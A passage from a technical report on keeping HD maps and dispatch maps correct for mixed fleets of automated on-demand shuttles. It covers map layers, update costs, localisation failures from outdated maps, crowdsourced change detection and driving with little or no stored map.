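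This saves time only if the class is described precisely enough to check. "Residential streets up to 30 km/h" would include the downhill turn in Herford. "Streets up to 30 km/h with gradients below 4%, at least 5.5 metres of clear width and 40 metres of view at every junction" would exclude the turn or require someone to measure it. Such limits would also make extensions easier, because the operator could add a street by submitting three measurements.

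An approval by class also needs a way to remove roads that no longer qualify. Under the German ordinance, an approval does not guarantee keepers that the area will stay available or that its conditions will stay the same. A tree or a new row of parking spaces can reduce the view along a street from 40 metres to 20. The street would then no longer belong to the class, even though its speed limit and its entry in the road database had not changed.

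## Making and updating maps for mixed fleets

A new row of parking spaces can take a street out of its approved class, and also makes the operator's maps wrong. If the fleet includes shuttles from several manufacturers, somebody has to correct the street in several HD maps and in the dispatch system's street map. ULTIMO expects its sites to have such mixed fleets. Konstantas and colleagues warn in the project's map study that these repeated corrections could seriously hinder the use of automated vehicles.

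### What an on-demand operator must keep correct

The study divides an HD map into four layers. Navya instead splits much of the same content into a sensor map and a road map, according to how the software uses it.

| Layer | Contents | How fast it changes | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road topology | Roads, lanes, bends, slopes | Over years | Map companies for the street network, a survey for the lanes |
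| Traffic control and landmarks | Signs, traffic lights, reference points for localisation | Whenever somebody adds or moves one | A survey, then the road authority or passing vehicles |
| Operator's annotations | Slow zones, permitted stops, rules for certain times of day | Whenever the operator changes a rule | The transport operator or authority |
| Road status | Traffic jams, roadworks, closures | Every minute | The road authority, traffic services, the fleet |

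People have to write the annotations, because a survey cannot produce them. A lidar can record a school building, for example, but a person has to decide that shuttles should slow to 15 km/h there between 7:30 and 8:15.

An on-demand operator has to keep all four layers right on every street that a booking might use. If relevant changes occur at a rate of *c* per kilometre per year, the network is *L* kilometres long and a change takes *D* years to reach the map, then on average

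*cLD*

places on the map are wrong at any moment. With one change per kilometre per year and a delay of one month, a 5 km loop has 0.4 wrong places. The 560 km of roads in Groruddalen have 47. Reducing the delay to a day would reduce the 47 to between one and two. Konstantas and colleagues report that commercial HD maps can take weeks or even months to include a change, which they consider unacceptable for automated vehicles.

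### From a survey to a finished map

A map goes through four stages of production, and each makes it harder for another manufacturer to use the result:

| Stage | What happens | Can another manufacturer use the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A survey vehicle records lidar points, camera images and its own position | Probably, because the file formats are standard, but the lidar may be too coarse |
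| Processing | Software removes noise and labels lanes, signs and buildings, and people check the labels | The cleaned data, yes; the labels depend on each company's training data |
| Fusion | Software combines the data from all sensors into one model | Unclear |
| Generation | Engineers convert the model into the format of one driving system | No |

The last stage exists because a driving system has to find and process map data very quickly, so its developers design the format around their own algorithms. They also choose different levels of detail. A denser lidar scan describes complicated surfaces better but takes more computing to process. The format can change even between versions of the same system. Manufacturers told Konstantas and colleagues that they keep their formats secret because a competitor could use them to work out the algorithms.

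The study therefore concludes that different driving systems will not be able to use one common HD map without changes. Yet CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, a summary of ULTIMO's work up to March 2024 on the EU's research website, lists progress in standardising HD maps as a key achievement. The two statements are compatible if the standard covers only the exchange of information between companies. CORDIS's *ULTIMO* page lists a later version of the study, which was meant to finalise the common model and identify what remained unresolved.

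International standards could also let two manufacturers exchange the position of a new stop sign, but each would still have to convert it into its own format. The same is true of open formats such as Lanelet2, which FZI's shuttles use. In November 2025, ISO published a second edition of 22726-1, which specifies the architecture and logical data model for static map data (ISO, 2025). A logical data model defines the kinds of objects a map can contain and how they relate, such as a stop line belonging to a lane. A separate ISO standard, 18750, covers current conditions in a "local dynamic map" (ISO, 2025).

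### Paying for the same street more than once

Konstantas and colleagues estimate the cost of a new HD map at "a few thousand EUR per KM". This includes the survey, cleaning the data, annotation, installation and maintenance, but they do not specify how many years of maintenance. At 3,000 euros per kilometre, as an illustration, the maps would cost:

| Vehicle types with incompatible maps | 5 km loop | 560 km network |
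|---|---|---|
| 1 | €15,000 | €1.68 million |
| 2 | €30,000 | €3.36 million |
| 3 | €45,000 | €5.04 million |

Mapping a loop is a small part of the cost of a shuttle service, but mapping a district costs 112,000 euros per vehicle with 15 shuttles of one type, the number ULTIMO planned for each site. Collecting data with ordinary cars, as Holo did in Oslo, may be cheaper than a lidar survey.

Sharing the early stages would help, but not as much as one might hope. If one map costs *C* and manufacturers can share a fraction *s* of the work, maps for *n* vehicle types cost

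*C*(*s* + (1 − *s*)*n*)

If 40% of the work could be shared, three maps of the large network would cost 3.7 million euros instead of 5.04 million, a saving of 27%. The 40% is a guess, because the study gives no breakdown of the costs. Somebody would also have to store the raw data, which for a medium-sized city amounts to several thousand terabytes.

Manufacturers currently include the mapping in the price of their vehicles or services, and the operator can't take the map to another manufacturer. Konstantas and colleagues suggest that operators use their tenders to require a new manufacturer to adopt the existing information in some layers at no extra cost. This should work best for the annotations, which the operator wrote. A manufacturer could still recover the cost by charging more for the vehicles.

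Starting from existing data can also save money. *Geo-Data-Driven HD Map Generation Workflow with Integrated Reference-Free Constraint-Based Verification* (2026) describes software that generates HD maps from geographic data and checks them against rules for road design and automated driving. To test the checks, the researchers compared the reported errors with the source data by hand and deliberately inserted defects. They describe the work as a feasibility study. Such a check can find a lane with an impossible bend, but it will miss a correctly drawn lane that the city has since closed.

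### The dispatch system's map

Dispatch systems usually work with a much simpler map, a graph in which junctions are points and streets are the lines between them. Each street has a length, a speed limit and sometimes a weight limit, and each junction has a list of permitted turns. This is enough to choose a vehicle and estimate when it will arrive, but not to steer it.

ULTIMO has three suppliers of dispatch software. ZF's system uses a graph of this kind. Padam builds a custom map for each service from the operator's list of stops and parking places, with different travel times for different times of day, and can bar the service's vehicles from certain streets. Trapeze accepts commercial, public or OpenStreetMap data and refines the speeds using its vehicles' actual trips. It can also reduce the speed on streets with roadworks or block them. In heavy snow, it can reduce the speed across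 a whole area and lift the restriction as ploughs clear the roads.

The basic street map changes less often. Trapeze usually receives a new version every quarter, but its customers normally expect fares to stay the same for a year. A new map can change the measured length of a trip, and therefore its price, so some operators prefer to keep the old map despite its errors.

Now suppose a passenger at a station books a ride to a clinic. The dispatch map shows a route of 0.9 km along Mill Lane. The operator has two types of shuttle, A and B. Engineers have validated Mill Lane for type A but not for type B, so type B's HD map excludes it. The dispatch system doesn't have this information and sends a type B shuttle because it is closer. What happens next depends on who chooses the streets:

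- If the vehicle's own navigation software chooses, as in ULTIMO's design, the shuttle takes a detour of 2.4 km. At 20 km/h the trip lasts 7.2 minutes instead of 2.7, so the passenger arrives 4.5 minutes late and the next pick-up is late as well.
- If the dispatch system prescribes the streets, the shuttle has to reject the route or stop before Mill Lane.
- If Mill Lane is the only way to the clinic, the trip is impossible, and the passenger may find out only after boarding.

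To prevent this, the dispatch system should search for a route only among the streets in

*D* ∩ *V*ᵢ ∩ *P*ᵢ ∩ *O*

where *D* is the dispatch map, *V*ᵢ the HD map for vehicle type *i*, *P*ᵢ the permit for that type and *O* the set of streets that are open at the moment. In the example, Mill Lane is missing from *V*_B, so the system would send the type A shuttle or offer a later arrival time.

The study contains conflicting views on how closely the maps should match. According to one passage, the two kinds of map must be "highly synchronized". But according to the section on Trapeze, this is unfeasible in the Nordic countries, where a public authority plans the trips and private companies run the vehicles, which they may also use for other work. The authority cannot require the companies to use its map. Trapeze's answer is to keep recalculating arrival times from the vehicles' reported positions.

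That works well when the maps disagree about travel times, which are only estimates anyway, but poorly when they disagree about whether a vehicle can use a street, because the problem shows up in the reported position only after the shuttle has stopped or turned away. The companies could solve this without adopting the authority's map by sending the authority a list of usable streets for each vehicle type and updating the list whenever it changes.

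### What a wrong map does to the vehicle

An outdated map can disrupt localisation even if every traffic rule on it is still correct. Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Localization for Autonomous Vehicles in Highway Scenes*, tested this with lidar recordings from automated trucks in Texas. A system failed if its position was off by more than 20 cm sideways or 50 cm lengthways, or its heading by more than 0.3 degrees. The table shows the failures of two widely used open-source systems and the team's own:

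| What changed or interfered | Recordings | Apollo | Autoware | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New road surface | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Mown roadside | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Lorries blocking the view | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Apollo relies mainly on how strongly the road surface reflects the laser, so new asphalt and repainted lines cause errors. Autoware relies on the shape of the surroundings, which mowing changes because it can lower the ground height the lidar detects by up to a metre. The team's system uses both reflectivity and shape because roadworks and mowing rarely change both at once. Its maps are updated daily.

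All three systems passed on nine urban recordings, where the software had many buildings, kerbs and markings to match, but the team had not chosen those recordings for changes to the road. A shuttle in a town centre probably copes with a mown verge, but the country roads north of Herford may be more like the Texan highway. Even changes over days or weeks can matter. *When and Where Localization Fails* (2025) compared lidar scans with maps from the surrounding weeks, after people had trimmed branches and parked cars had moved. Matching each point to a nearby surface was much more stable than matching it to another point, especially in dense vegetation.

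Perception suffers when the software relies too much on the map. *Uni-PrevPredMap* (2025) criticises earlier programs that combine an HD map with live images for assuming an ideal map and performing worse when it is outdated or incomplete. Relying on the sensors instead is not always right either. *NavMapFusion* points out that a conflict between the map and the sensors may mean that the road has changed or only that something is blocking the view. If the software can't find a kerb that is on the map, builders may have removed it, or a lorry may be parked in front of it.

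The planner can go wrong even when localisation works, as in the Ann Arbor example of a junction with a new priority rule. In a mixed fleet, such an error may affect only some of the shuttles. If the operator moves a stop but forgets to update one of the HD maps, the shuttles using that map will go to the old stop while passengers wait at the new one.

Roadworks combine all these problems, because lanes, signs and rules change together, often for only a few days. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reported in June that Waymo had taken its robotaxis off freeways after some entered construction zones. Walford does not attribute these entries to a map error, but the case shows that current road status affects safety as well as travel time.

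### How vehicles detect changes

Vehicles can find map errors during normal service by comparing what they detect with what the map contains. Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping*, describe how a fleet can turn such reports into an update:

1. One vehicle detects a mismatch, such as an unknown traffic sign, and reports it to a server.
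2. The server asks every vehicle that passes through the area to upload the signs it detects.
3. Software groups these detections by type of sign and then by position, so that two different signs on one post stay separate.
4. When the result is reliable enough, the server changes the map, sends it to the fleet and ends the request.

The team, from Renault and the university in Compiègne, simulated this on 1.2 km of urban road with 33 signs. The simulated cameras missed about 10% of signs and misread 5%. The team scored the resulting map with the F1 score, which reaches 1 only if the map contains every real sign and no false ones. The score rose from about 0.75 with 5 vehicles to about 0.95 with more than 25, and the team concluded that about 30 journeys by different vehicles are enough.

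On a fixed route, a shuttle that passes every ten minutes makes 30 journeys in five hours. In an on-demand area, a cul-de-sac with one booking a week would take seven months to get as many, unless the operator sends a shuttle there on purpose.

Thirty journeys by two shuttles are also worth less than 30 by different vehicles. In the simulation, each camera has a constant error, for example from the way it is mounted, and a random error that differs for every sign. If the standard deviations of these errors are σ_c and σ_r, the average position from *n* journeys by *m* vehicles has a standard deviation of

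√(σ_c²/*m* + σ_r²/*n*)

If vehicles typically have a constant error of 0.5 metres and an error of 1 metre that varies between journeys, averaging 30 journeys leaves a typical error of 20 cm when every journey uses a different vehicle, but 40 cm when two shuttles make all of them. Only better calibration or more vehicles would reduce the contribution of the constant error.

Detecting a change from a single pass is much harder. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mostly by researchers at Alibaba's logistics company Cainiao, describes a neural network that takes live camera images and a stored map. The network sorts the map's features into those that still exist and those that have gone, and looks for new ones. The researchers tested it on TbV, a public dataset recorded by cars in places where the road had changed. The network had to classify each scene as changed or unchanged, including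 scenes where pedestrian crossings had been added or removed.

| Method | Changed scenes recognised | Unchanged scenes recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method published with TbV | 40.0% | 68.2% | 54.1% |
| RTMap | 48.9% | 66.0% | 57.4% |

RTMap missed 51% of the changed scenes and raised a false alarm in 34% of the unchanged ones. These two error rates average about 42.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

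These rates are far too high for an operator to act on every alarm. If one pass in 1,000 goes through a changed place, the fleet would produce about 340 false alarms for each real change and still miss that change about half the time. Combining passes helps. If the server marked a place as changed after at least 13 alarms in 30 passes, and errors were independent, it would miss about 21% of changes and wrongly mark about 19% of unchanged places. The real result would probably be worse because the errors are not independent. For example, a shadow that looks like a crossing can fool the same shuttle at the same hour every day.

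Even so, Du and colleagues found that detecting changes helps a vehicle immediately. When their software ignored map features it classified as outdated, its average sideways error fell from 16.3 to 12.5 cm.

Repairing a map is a separate problem from detecting a change. *SceneEdited* (2025) introduces a dataset for testing whether software can correct a lidar point map using camera images. Its developers found no earlier dataset that allowed such a test at city scale.

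### Driving with little or no HD map

If a vehicle could build its map while driving, the operator would not have to pay for surveys or convert a map for every manufacturer. Konstantas and colleagues concede that this would entirely solve the problem of mapping costs if the technology works as promised. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) supports the idea with experience from a campus, the setting most like a shuttle's. Its researchers could not obtain a correct map for an area under construction, and they call reliably detecting every local change "still an open problem". The change-detection results on TbV support that assessment.

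Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel, started commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. Huxiu's *特斯拉Cybercab正式投入运营，中国无人驾驶何时迎来无方向盘时代？* (2026) reports that it uses eight cameras, has no lidar and does not depend on an HD map. TMTPost's *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* reports that Tesla had registered 420 automated vehicles in Texas by that date, including 45 Cybercabs, and that the Cybercabs carry paying passengers only in parts of Austin. A car can therefore drive passengers without an HD map, although Tesla still restricts where it does so. This small service is weak evidence that a shuttle could also manage without one when it has to reach 135 set stops and pull up to a kerb at each.

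The best argument for a stored map is that sensors cannot detect a road hidden behind something else. In *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025), three vehicles hid the edge of the road from a car that was building its map as it drove, and the planner chose a path straight into the kerb. In another scene, a lane line disappeared from the map between two images while the car prepared to overtake. Li and colleagues also show a case where the software did not detect a ramp ahead and planned a dangerous path straight on.

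Turns at junctions are particularly difficult, and an on-demand shuttle may have to make one on any trip. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) compared a conventional A* search planner with the learned planner from UniAD, a research system. Both received the same live perception in a simulator. The conventional planner did much better when other cars were in the way. In scenes with a standing car, for example, it scored 45.4 and the learned planner scored 26.6. But the conventional planner left the route more often in turns, because the perception system often failed to detect the side road the car was supposed to take.

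Du and colleagues measured how much earlier drives help. On six straight sections, the best existing method without a map from earlier drives reached an average precision of 39.9, while their system reached 57.6 on its third pass. On nine sections with turns, the scores were 28.0 and 55.4. The stored map helped more on the sections with turns, where live mapping was weaker, though 15 sections are a small sample. The data also came from cars, as in the studies of hidden roads.

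A vehicle may gain much of this benefit without a full HD map. *NavMapFusion* uses an ordinary navigation map to fill in roads that are hidden or far away. *D2HDMap* (2026) stores only drivelines, the invisible lines along which traffic moves, and leaves the software to detect lane markings and kerbs. *D2HDMap* argues that drivelines take less effort to create and update than a full map. *PriorEye* (2026) gives a driving model stored street-level photographs along the centre of its intended lane. On a benchmark for cars, HD maps improved the model's driving score, but the photographs improved it more, by 3.7 points. Photographs also go out of date, so this approach saves more work in making a map than in keeping it current.

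Accurate maps still seem to work best for predicting what other road users will do. *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (2026) cites an experiment in which carefully made HD maps consistently gave better predictions than maps built during the drive or no map. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, warns that the benefit depends on locating the vehicle precisely. Both papers deal with cars.

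HD maps help less with exact stopping than one might expect. Du and colleagues credit such maps with centimetre-level precision in parking, but their own camera-based system had average errors of 12 cm sideways and 59 cm lengthways on nuScenes, another car dataset. The lidar systems on the Texan trucks were far more accurate on urban roads, with typical sideways errors of 2 to 3 cm. However, these errors are relative to the map, so the shuttle still has to measure the gap to the real kerb with its own sensors, as at the bus stop in Aachen. It needs the map mainly to know where along the street to stop.

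That place is in the operator's annotations, which no camera can replace. Sensors can detect 30 metres of free kerb, but not that the operator has forbidden stopping there on school mornings. For public transport, Konstantas and colleagues therefore favour combining a stored map with changes that shuttles detect and share with the rest of the fleet. A shuttle that builds its own map would still need the operator's rules, and its software would have to attach them to the right piece of kerb each time it rebuilt the map.
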